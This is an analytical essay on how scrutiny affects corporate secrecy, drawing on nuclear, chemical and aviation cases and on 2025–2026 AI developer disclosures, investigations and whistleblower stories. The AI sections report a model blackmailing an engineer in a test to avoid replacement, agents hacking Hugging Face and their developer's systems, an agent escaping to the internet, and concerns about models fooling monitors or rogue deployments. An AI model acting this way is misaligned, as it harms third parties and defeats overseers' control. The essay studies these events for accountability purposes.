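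The measure compares the share of relevant indicators a company reports with the share of its environmental damage those indicators represent. A company that reports eight of ten indicators looks 80% transparent, but if those eight account for only 30% of the damage it does, it is hiding most of the harm.

Marquis and Toffel found that the dirtiest companies were less selective about what they disclosed than cleaner companies, even though they have more to hide. This was particularly true in countries where they faced more scrutiny, which the researchers had predicted would be stronger in places with more environmental groups and better protection for civil liberties. They argue that heavy polluters attract attention and so run a greater risk of being caught in a misleading report.

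This is fairly good evidence that more scrutiny can make companies less defensive, although countries with many environmental groups differ from others in many other ways. The result also depends on outsiders being able to estimate what a company has left out. They can often do this for pollution, because factories of the same type have roughly similar emissions, but it is much harder to do for a hidden fault in a single plant.

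### Plans written to reassure

When outsiders demand proof that an organization can handle a disaster, it may write a plan that nobody could carry out. The sociologist Lee Clarke called such plans "fantasy documents" in *Mission Improbable* (1999). His examples include plans for cleaning up oil spills in Alaska, evacuating the area around the Shoreham nuclear plant and recovering from a nuclear war. The planners may have been sincere, but they had little relevant experience, so they treated an unfamiliar disaster as a larger version of something they understood.

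Before the Exxon Valdez spill, Alyeska's plan promised that equipment would reach a spill within about five hours. The barge that was supposed to carry the equipment was out of service on the night of the spill, and the equipment took about 14 hours to arrive. The plan would probably have been unrealistic even if the barge had arrived on time, because nobody had ever recovered most of a very large spill from open water.

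BP's spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico listed walruses among the animals it might need to protect, although none live there. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, congressional investigators found that four other oil companies had almost identical plans, three of which also mentioned walruses. The companies had satisfied regulators with paperwork that nobody had read carefully, and closer scrutiny would have helped.

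Scrutiny contributes to defensiveness when critics and regulators treat any admission of uncertainty as a reason to refuse permission. Shoreham's owner could hardly admit that it did not know whether an evacuation would work, because its licence depended on convincing the NRC that it would. But outsiders also helped expose the plan's weaknesses. Intervenors challenged the results of the company's 1986 evacuation exercise, and a licensing board decided in 1988 that the exercise had revealed fundamental flaws. It is harder to reassure people with an independently judged drill than with a written plan.

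### The Bayer plant in West Virginia

In August 2008 a chemical vessel exploded at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, killing two workers. Union Carbide had once owned the plant, which still made and stored methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people in Bhopal. A tank holding several tons of it stood less than 100 feet from the explosion but did not leak.

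The Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, planned a public meeting near the plant in March 2009. Bayer objected that because the plant was on a navigable river, a port security law restricted what the board could reveal. The company also marked about 2,000 pages of documents as sensitive. The board postponed the meeting.

In April, Bayer's American chief executive, William Buckner, told a House subcommittee that the company had real security concerns, but he acknowledged that it also had business reasons for secrecy. It wanted to limit bad publicity and avoid public pressure to store less methyl isocyanate or stop making it.

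The security argument had some basis, because a terrorist could use a map of the tanks. But Bayer was also trying to prevent a debate about the most direct way to make the plant safer. The debate was productive when it happened. The board held its meeting two days after the testimony, and in August Bayer announced that it would cut its stock of the gas by 80%. In 2011, after residents sued, Bayer gave up plans to resume production, although it had already intended to stop in 2012 because it was withdrawing a pesticide made with the gas. In 2010 Congress passed a law against using the security label to prevent embarrassment.

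Bayer became secretive because it expected scrutiny to have an effect. A company that thinks it can ignore its neighbours has less reason to hide anything from them, so defensiveness can be a sign that outsiders have some power. Outsiders still need a way to overcome the secrecy, and in this case they relied on a congressional committee.

### The research that the NRC abandoned

Defensive companies can also limit what a regulator learns. *Social Scientists in an Adversarial Environment* (Wellock, 2021) describes the NRC's attempt to study how a nuclear plant's management affects its safety. The agency had long believed it should regulate plants and not people, because interfering in management would destroy the owner's sense of responsibility. The Three Mile Island accident and mishaps at other plants led it to look at management anyway. Its relations with the industry became hostile, and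 it hired social scientists to provide an objective basis for its judgments.

*Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022), an essay on Understanding Society that draws on Wellock's article, reports that researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory identified more than 20 promising organizational factors, in areas such as communication and decision making. They proposed to measure these factors with surveys, checklists and structured interviews. The methods were expensive and intrusive, and plant operators fiercely opposed them. The researchers also struggled to show that the factors matched the plants' safety records. Some of the NRC's own engineers dismissed such research as "fluffy".

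The NRC abandoned the research in the mid-1990s, which Wellock attributes to inconclusive results and industry resistance. It later adopted a system that relied on numerical indicators of plant performance. Owners may have worried that opponents would quote a poor management rating in a licensing case, but a company can resist an intrusive regulator whether or not the public is watching. The episode is therefore better evidence about defensiveness towards regulators than towards citizen groups.

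In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's lid. The reactor had come dangerously close to losing its cooling water. The NRC then brought some of the earlier research back into its inspections. Wellock, the NRC's historian, thinks the agency's oversight became stable only after it included experts on safety culture. The essay's assessment is gloomier. It says the NRC imposed management requirements on Davis-Besse but did not extend them to other plants.

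In *Organizational safety factors research lessons learned*, Ryan (2009) concludes that such research can produce useful results for a regulator only if the industry cooperates. This gives companies close to a veto over research that might embarrass them.

### The case for confidentiality

People may be more honest about their mistakes if they know the public will not read what they say. After Three Mile Island, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Its teams include engineers from other companies, and it keeps their reports confidential. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes the system. The institute rated the plants and showed the ratings to a private meeting of chief executives, where a poor rating was embarrassing.

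Engineers have good reason to be more candid with such a team than with an intervenor's lawyer, because the inspectors understand the work, want to improve it and cannot use an admission to block a licence. The inspectors meet most of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions for a useful audience, except that they too arrive after many decisions have been made.

However, private criticism is easy to ignore. The institute warned the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania about poor management for years, with little effect. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute's president then wrote the company a scathing letter. The letter became public, and the company's two top executives soon left. The confidential reports had identified the problem correctly, but the company's leaders acted only when they faced a closed plant and public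 disgrace.

#### The Critical Mass ruling

In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, an anti-nuclear group founded by Ralph Nader, asked the NRC for the institute's reports on safety incidents at nuclear plants. The institute had given the agency these reports on condition that it not pass them on. The NRC refused the request, and the group sued under the Freedom of Information Act.

In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled for the NRC, holding that commercial information given voluntarily to the government is confidential if the provider would not ordinarily release it to the public. Under the previous test, the government had to show that disclosure was likely to cause harm, such as making it harder to obtain similar information. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on the court, dissented and wanted to keep that test.

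The majority had a point, because if the institute had stopped sharing its reports, the NRC would have known less and the public would have gained nothing. But the new test depended on the provider's habits, so a company could strengthen its claim to secrecy by consistently keeping such information from the public. The ruling covered only information that companies volunteer, and the NRC could still have required companies to submit reports. The same reasoning could let the American government withhold test results that AI developers choose to share with it.

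#### Incident reporting in aviation and medicine

Aviation has found a better compromise. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

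The FAA responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has run it since 1976 because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA removes the names from each report, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Anyone can search a database of the anonymous reports.

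The aviation incident reporting system publishes mistakes without identifying who made them, so outsiders can learn about hazards and people aren't discouraged from reporting them. Anonymity works well here because thousands of crews fly similar aircraft. It would be harder to disguise the source of a report about the only plant, or the only AI model, of its kind.

Confidential reporting does not guarantee improvement either. *Duties of Candour in Healthcare* examines proposals to let British health workers speak to accident investigators in a confidential "safe space". Supporters argue that withholding some of the truth from injured patients and their families is justified because everyone benefits from what investigators learn. According to the article, however, reviews have found little evidence that existing incident reporting systems make patients safer, and nobody has shown that a safe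 space would do better.

#### Candour or pressure?

Keeping hazard reports confidential is worthwhile if the increase in reporting outweighs the loss of outside pressure to fix the hazards. Suppose staff would report 100 hazards a year in confidence, and managers would fix half of them. If publishing the reports cut the number to 60 but led managers to fix 90%, the organization would fix 54 hazards instead of 50. If publishing cut the number to 40, the organization would fix only 36 at the same 90% rate.

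Nobody has good figures of this kind for a nuclear plant or an AI company. But the calculation suggests keeping early, informal reports private and publishing what the organization does about them. For example, outsiders could ask a year later how many of the problems on the Diablo Canyon manager's list the plant had solved, without seeing the list itself.

### The Claude Opus 4 system card

In May 2025 Anthropic published a system card of about 120 pages for its new Claude Opus 4 model. In one test, the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails showing that the company was about to replace it with another AI model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model little choice but to accept replacement or blackmail the engineer. The model tried blackmail in 84% of trials, even when the emails said that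 its replacement shared its values. When it had more options, it usually preferred milder ones, such as pleading with managers.

TechCrunch reported in its headline that the model "turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline". The article explained that this happened in a test, but someone who read only the headline could easily think Claude had threatened a real person.

Critics of such coverage argue that it punishes developers for being careful and open. A developer that publishes an alarming test result gets bad headlines that it could have avoided by never running the test. Other developers might then test less, publish less or describe their results so blandly that no reporter would notice.

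At least one Anthropic researcher retreated slightly. Sam Bowman had posted on X that the model might contact the press or regulators if it thought a user was doing something seriously wrong. After an angry reaction, he deleted the post and said people were taking it out of context. The system card, which described the same behaviour, stayed online.

Anthropic's later publications do not suggest that the company became quieter. In June 2025 it published blackmail tests of 16 models, and found that models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI would sometimes resort to blackmail too. The research was useful, but it also helped Anthropic's reputation by showing that the problem was not unique to Claude. In August, Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of safety tests on each other's models. In September, Anthropic released a system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that was longer than the one for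 Opus 4. It reported much better behaviour, but also disclosed that the model sometimes said it suspected it was being tested, which made the good results harder to trust.

The coverage may therefore have done more good than harm, since it drew some unwelcome attention to other companies' models and did not stop Anthropic from publishing. It also did not obviously hurt the business. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion that September, about three times its March valuation.

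But Anthropic is a poor test of whether bad publicity silences developers, because it presents itself as unusually concerned about safety and gains some credibility from admitting problems. Several developers have released models with late or missing safety reports, but the blackmail headlines cannot explain all of these cases, because some happened before the headlines appeared. Outsiders also cannot count the tests that a company decided not to run. AI companies have other defensive options, including legal pressure on critics and agreements that stop former staff from criticizing them.

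System cards also come at a bad time for self-criticism, because staff who have already decided to release a model have strong reason to justify that decision. Lerner and Tetlock's findings suggest that outside experts would have more influence if they questioned the testers before the decision and had not already made up their minds about the company.

The incidents of July 2026 gave AI developers a stronger reason to stay quiet than any news coverage. After Anthropic searched its own records and disclosed its models' break-ins, it received a letter from members of Congress and a federal subpoena. Both inquiries were reasonable, but a developer that had never searched its records would probably have faced neither. A regulator could reduce this problem by being more lenient with developers that report their own violations, as the NRC was at Diablo Canyon.

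## What can outsiders see inside an AI developer, and how soon?

Outsiders can test a released AI model far more freely than nuclear intervenors could test a reactor. They see much less of what a developer does before release and depend mainly on the developer's own account of it, which often arrives weeks later and is hard to check.

### The released model

Opponents of the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant had to argue from drawings, calculations and geology because they could not test whether the plant would withstand an earthquake. By contrast, anyone with an account can send a released AI model the same dangerous request a thousand times and publish the results, and other people can repeat the test. Some developers, such as DeepSeek and Mistral, also let people download models, so outsiders can examine how the models work internally or retrain them to see how easily the safeguards can be removed.

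Such tests find only what the testers think to look for, and most begin after the company has decided to release the model. They also miss any model that stays inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible for that attack was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. By testing ChatGPT, outsiders could at best have gotten a hint of what the prototype would do.

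### System cards and safety frameworks

Outsiders learn how a developer built and tested a model mostly from the developer's own documents, chiefly system cards and safety frameworks. A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities the developer will look for and what it will do if it finds them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the adoption of model and system cards as uneven and says that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

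Researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers on 100 items of disclosure in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The average score in the 2025 edition was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 and xAI 14. The researchers had changed some of the items and added several secretive companies, so the fall exaggerates how much individual developers changed. The index also covers training data, how customers use a model and other topics, so a company could gain points without revealing anything more about safety. Even so, IBM, the highest scorer, makes models that are well behind the best, and no frontier developer reached 50.

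Even a willing reader may struggle to work out what a company has promised. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it says explains how its practices fit Californian and European law (OpenAI, 2026). Legal thresholds of computing power determine which models this framework covers. The company's older Preparedness Framework does not depend on those thresholds, may define catastrophic risk differently, and includes practices that go further than the law. An outsider has to read both and then guess which promises a regulator could enforce.

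### What the disclosure laws reveal

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both make some of these voluntary documents mandatory for large developers. The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it complies with the AI Act.

| | What the public can read | What only officials receive | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
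|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Incident reports, and regular summaries of the risks from internal use | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework | Incident reports | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Summaries, where these help to manage the risks | The full framework, incident reports, and a report on each model that includes its internal uses | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

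The most revealing material goes to officials, and California exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law. Starting in 2027, the state must publish a yearly account of incidents without naming the companies, but so few companies have to report that the account may have to be vague to keep them anonymous.

SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly. Most of its categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so whether OpenAI had to report it under SB 53 depends largely on how one reads the deception category.

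The penalties are small. A first violation of New York's RAISE Act can cost up to $1 million (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026), which is 0.2% of the $500 million in yearly revenue at which the law begins to apply. But the laws make published promises more useful. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so developers have a legal reason to be careful about what they claim in their frameworks.

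### Internal deployment

A developer's staff usually work with its best models before anyone else knows about them. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, put this period at weeks or months, and note that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available internally for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions that developers should answer about models doing sensitive internal work, such as writing training code or running safety tests. They would include models that customers can also use. Otherwise a company could stop reporting on a model's internal work simply by putting it on sale. Some of the questions are pointed:

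- Do models usually work for seconds, minutes, hours or days before a person steps in?
- How many of the changes to the system that trains new models does a human expert review?
- Has the company tested whether a model can consistently fool the software that monitors it?
- What share of the company's internal computing goes to these models?

They also want benchmark scores at every major internal update, or every 90 days if that comes sooner.

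Even rough answers would be useful. If the share of training changes that a human expert reviewed fell from 90% to 20% in a year, outsiders would know that the company was relying much more on its models, or on automatic checks, to catch mistakes, though they would have to trust the company's figures.

### Degrees of access

An outside assessor's access can range from an ordinary customer account to a desk in the developer's office. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to make a dangerous virus. An assessor who can only send it questions cannot easily tell whether it is capable of giving correct instructions. Testing a version that was not trained to refuse would settle that. The assessor might also learn from company documents whether staff had already found that the model could give the instructions, and from logs whether anyone inside the company had obtained them.

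| What the assessor gets | What it can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | What the model does under the conditions tested | What it could do without its safeguards, and why it behaves as it does |
| Raw reasoning, versions without safeguards, or the model's internal workings | Abilities that the safeguards hide, and some of the reasons for its behaviour | How the company uses and monitors the model |
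| Documents and interviews with staff | What the company's rules are, and what its staff knew | Whether daily practice follows the rules |
| Live systems, logs and training data | Whether safeguards work in practice, how often a problem has occurred, and perhaps what caused it | Anything outside the agreed scope |

Most assessors still have only the kinds of access near the top of this table. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) observe in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that third parties have typically tested models through the same kind of connection that customers use, and have seldom seen the systems around them. Such tests can miss problems in those systems. For example, a model might behave perfectly in a test while the company gives its internal copy passwords it does not need.

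Training data is probably the hardest thing for outsiders to get. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants to search training records to learn how often similar behaviour had happened before. For the most thorough investigations, METR would also like experiments that remove parts of the data to see whether the behaviour goes away. Without such searches and experiments, an assessor can describe what a model did but can say little about why training produced that behaviour.

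### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR has had the deepest access that any outside assessor has publicly described. Between February 16 and March 16, 2026, it studied AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and see their raw reasoning. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI and how fast their models were improving.

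METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that these agents plausibly could have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to stop. Nobody could have reached that conclusion by testing public products, because it depends on the agents' permissions and who is watching them, as well as on their abilities.

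The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any company could withdraw silently until it had approved the private information METR wanted to publish, so readers cannot tell whether another company took part and then left. The companies could also remove or anonymize private information about themselves, and METR flagged a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

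METR acknowledges that needing the companies' goodwill affected its report. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These were reasonable concessions for a first attempt, since the alternative was probably no report. But a regulator or a customer would want to know which of the four companies was the most careless.

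### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood spent six days in OpenAI's offices over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and studied about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that joined the attack despite recognizing that it went beyond their task.

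The most encouraging part of the investigation is that the team could check whether it had received a fair selection of the evidence, which outsiders can rarely do. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR noted that this sample was limited, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 more, some of them duplicates, found with a much simpler search. The investigators then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each one to a transcript. They estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board.

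Much remained out of reach. The investigators could not question the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI had deactivated it, and they had to ask for data instead of looking through OpenAI's systems themselves. The agreed scope left out several important subjects:

- whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate
- whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern
- how training had produced the behaviour
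- the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems
- whether OpenAI's planned repairs would work

The team also had more transcripts than it could read. If they averaged only a million tokens each, or about 750,000 words, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years. Many were several times longer. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They found errors in its work, worried that it was too sympathetic to the agents it was studying, and could not rule out that it had lied to them.

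METR wrote the report, but OpenAI could remove any non-public information from it. The private version contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. METR paraphrased some of the others and says that no unexplained removal mattered to its conclusions. It also changed some of the emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI. METR acknowledges worrying that the report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

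OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day as METR's 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not check its claims. Readers therefore had only OpenAI's own account of whether it had fixed its security.

### OpenAI's pauses

A pause in training is a good test of what outsiders can see, because it happens almost entirely inside the company. OpenAI disclosed three pauses of different kinds between July and September 2026.

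| What OpenAI halted | When | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal access to a model for long-running tasks | Before July 20 | July 20, after limited access had resumed |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, starting in late July | August 18 |
| Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | After an incident on September 20, until October 1 | September 25 |

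The earliest pause came after limited internal use revealed failures that OpenAI's tests had missed. The public learned of it from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which also described the tests and monitoring the company had added since the pause.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by earning rewards, on its latest models for two weeks. A hint of this came on August 10, when a news item on Rep. Lieu's congressional website, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), mentioned that OpenAI had halted some "internal activities" involving a new model. Eight days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed the two-week pause and added that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold.

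The public heard sooner about an incident in September. On September 20 an agent in training found a way to reach a public chatbot, although it was not supposed to have internet access. OpenAI stopped that training run, and later decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It disclosed the incident and the wider pause on September 25. The end of the pause took longer to become clear. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates it to October 1, but the company's detailed post on resuming, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, did not appear until October 23.

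No outsider appears to have verified that any of these pauses happened as described, and the company's own statements did not quite match. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, quotes an OpenAI researcher who wrote that "all inference" for the most capable models had stopped, meaning that nobody was running them at all. The incident report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), limited this to inference with tools. The researcher may have been writing loosely, but an outsider could not find out which version was right. Watching a data centre's electricity use would not help much, because the company could use the same computers to serve customers.

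There are still reasons to believe OpenAI's account. SB 53 does not require a company to announce a pause, and OpenAI admitted in the September report that its safety argument had assumed the model could not reach the internet. A company inventing a pause to look responsible would probably have left out such an embarrassing detail. But OpenAI has not always disclosed incidents promptly. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* describes another incident that the company did not disclose while it dealt with the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has since begun working on rules for when to disclose such incidents.

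Outsiders were better at finding what the agents had done on other people's computers. Transluce, an independent AI research firm, reported evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20, and Kahn could not get a response from OpenAI about it. Transluce also said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. Condon (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company had not confirmed this. An agent that reaches the internet can leave traces that its developer does not control, but evidence of whether a training run has stopped or secretly continued is in the developer's own records, so checking a pause would require someone with access to them.

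### How much time do testers get?

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test some new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster. METR said the same month that it had relatively little time to test o3, a model OpenAI was about to release.

It is hard to say whether testers have more time now, because developers do not routinely publish how long they allow and none of the new laws sets a minimum. There are some good signs, though. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the announcement, and OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release. OpenAI also estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, which is a considerable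 expense.

An assessor given a generous testing period can still finish too late if new models arrive quickly. If a developer releases four models in seven weeks, the releases are about 12 to 16 days apart, depending on whether the seven weeks include a gap after the last release. At that pace, about five to seven more models would appear during a three-month study of one of them. An inquiry lasting six months, like the NRC's quickest hearings, would finish 11 to 15 models later. Few companies could keep up such a pace all year, so these are probably upper limits.

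How much this matters depends on how similar the models are. If each release has a 10% chance of overturning the assessor's main finding, the chance that at least one of six releases will overturn it is about 47% (1 − 0.9⁶). If each release has a 2% chance, the figure is about 11%. A score on a hacking test might change with every model, while a finding that nobody reads the monitoring system's alarms would stay true until the company hired someone to read them.

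METR's experience suggests that outsiders can still publish useful work in time. It published the Frontier Risk Report on May 19, about nine weeks after the assessment period ended. In it, METR warned that the agents' ability to sustain a rogue deployment would probably increase substantially within months. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack came out five weeks after OpenAI disclosed its own role, while Congress took 18 months to investigate the Boeing 737 MAX. METR was faster partly because it accepted a narrow scope, whereas the Boeing committee could also pursue evidence in the regulator's files.

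### The companies' case for secrecy and speed

The best argument for secrecy is security. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed a flaw in widely used software when it announced that it had resumed training. Publishing the details of such a flaw before anyone can fix it would help hackers. A detailed description of a company's monitoring could also help an attacker, or a misbehaving model, evade it.

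Companies also worry that disclosures would help competitors. A rival could learn that a new training run had begun, copy a way of using models in research, or train its own model on published reasoning. If one company revealed that it was moving much more of its computing to internal research, others might feel they had to move theirs too. In their paper on internal deployment, Charnock and colleagues think companies can address most of these concerns by publishing general summaries, delaying some details, and showing the rest to regulators or to assessors who have signed confidentiality agreements.

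That seems right for trade secrets, but it does not help with facts that are merely embarrassing. A company that lets models work for days with little supervision may fear that disclosing this would draw public criticism or a regulator's attention. That fear is an understandable motive for secrecy, but it is also the clearest reason for outsiders to want the information. Having assessors on site has other drawbacks for the company, because they take up staff time and may find evidence that a court could later demand.

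The first argument for speed is competition. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals, and has proposed common rules for when companies must stop and show that their safeguards work. OpenAI has paused its own training, which gives its argument some credibility, but the rules would also slow its competitors.

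Developers can also argue that some faults appear only in use. OpenAI concluded this after its tests did not predict the long-running model's failures. If so, developers may learn little from another month of the same tests and more from a cautious release to a few users.

Slower release would not necessarily let outsiders see more. If a company holds a model back for six more weeks, the testers it has chosen get more time, but everyone else has to wait six weeks longer to examine the model. Meanwhile, staff may already be using it to help build the next one.

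## What have journalists and insiders brought to light about AI developers?

Journalists have exposed a good deal about how AI companies treat their staff and customers, but much less about how they train and test their models. Most of the important stories came from insiders or leaked documents. The companies changed most when they could not dispute a document that reporters had.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

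In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed one reason former OpenAI employees rarely criticized the company. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) described an exit agreement with a non-disparagement clause, which banned them from criticizing OpenAI for life. They also could not admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

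Sam Altman apologized the next day, writing that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision, as quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Vox then published company documents. According to Business Insider, one from April 2023 had Altman's signature and gave the company broad power over former employees' equity. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* said the documents suggested that Altman did know. The signature does not prove that he had read the clause, but it made his apology less convincing. OpenAI said it would release former employees from the ban and would not cancel their equity.

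This story had the clearest effect of the five described here. It was about the company's conduct rather than a hazard, but it let people who knew about hazards speak more freely. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter demanding a "right to warn" the public. One of them, William Saunders, told senators that September about OpenAI's weak security.

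### Meta's rules for chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters obtained more than 200 pages of Meta's internal rules on what its chatbots could say. The rules allowed chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children and to give false medical information, according to Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), a reprint of the Reuters story. Computing's *Meta’s AI guidelines allowed chatbots to engage in sexualised chats with minors* reports that Meta confirmed the document was genuine but said it had removed some of the passages after Reuters raised concerns.

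Senator Josh Hawley demanded Meta's records the day after the story appeared. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, Hawley (2025) complained that the company had retracted the rules only after they became public. The reporting later won a Pulitzer Prize.

Senator Edward Markey had written to Meta about its chatbots in September 2023, according to a later letter from him. In April 2025, still before the leak, the Wall Street Journal reported that the chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with testers posing as children. Meta restricted some of this behaviour but called the tests manufactured. The leaked rules were harder to dismiss because they showed that Meta had approved some of these conversations. Such conversations were a real hazard to children, though not the type of catastrophe that most AI safety laws address.

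### Ignored warnings at OpenAI

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) is closer to the nuclear cases. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees warned executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees, who stayed anonymous, said the company added no security measures in response. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

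The emails concerned a serious hazard, but the story appeared on September 29, more than two months after the attack. By then Congress was investigating and OpenAI had paused some of its training, so it is hard to credit the article with any particular change. It did help address whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, which METR's investigation of the attack had not covered. As at Millstone, insiders had noticed the problem long before the public heard of it.

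In November, Reuters reported on concerns about who could access OpenAI's code and internal tools. Its five sources said some of the warnings dated from before ChatGPT's release in 2022, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI disputes the criticism and says it protects its sensitive systems.

### The fired safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal broke the story (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The researchers then published a letter under their own names.

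Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, said OpenAI told him, without giving details, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and not only in their work with outside evaluators. The company denied firing anyone for raising concerns.

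Outsiders cannot tell who is right because OpenAI has not published its evidence, although it may have good reason to keep disciplinary records private. The company said publicly that it still supported outside evaluation and agreed with the researchers' recommendations. Later that month, 20 House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The dispute was about company politics, but it could affect safety if the next employee assigned to help METR decides to say as little as possible.

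### Views inside Anthropic

In late November, the week after Anthropic's shares began trading, Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, the article reported that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. It also drew on public remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and on an old product slide, disclosed in a lawsuit, that described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

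Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He distinguished letting AI govern society, which he opposes, from letting it do a task such as driving a car or designing a drug.

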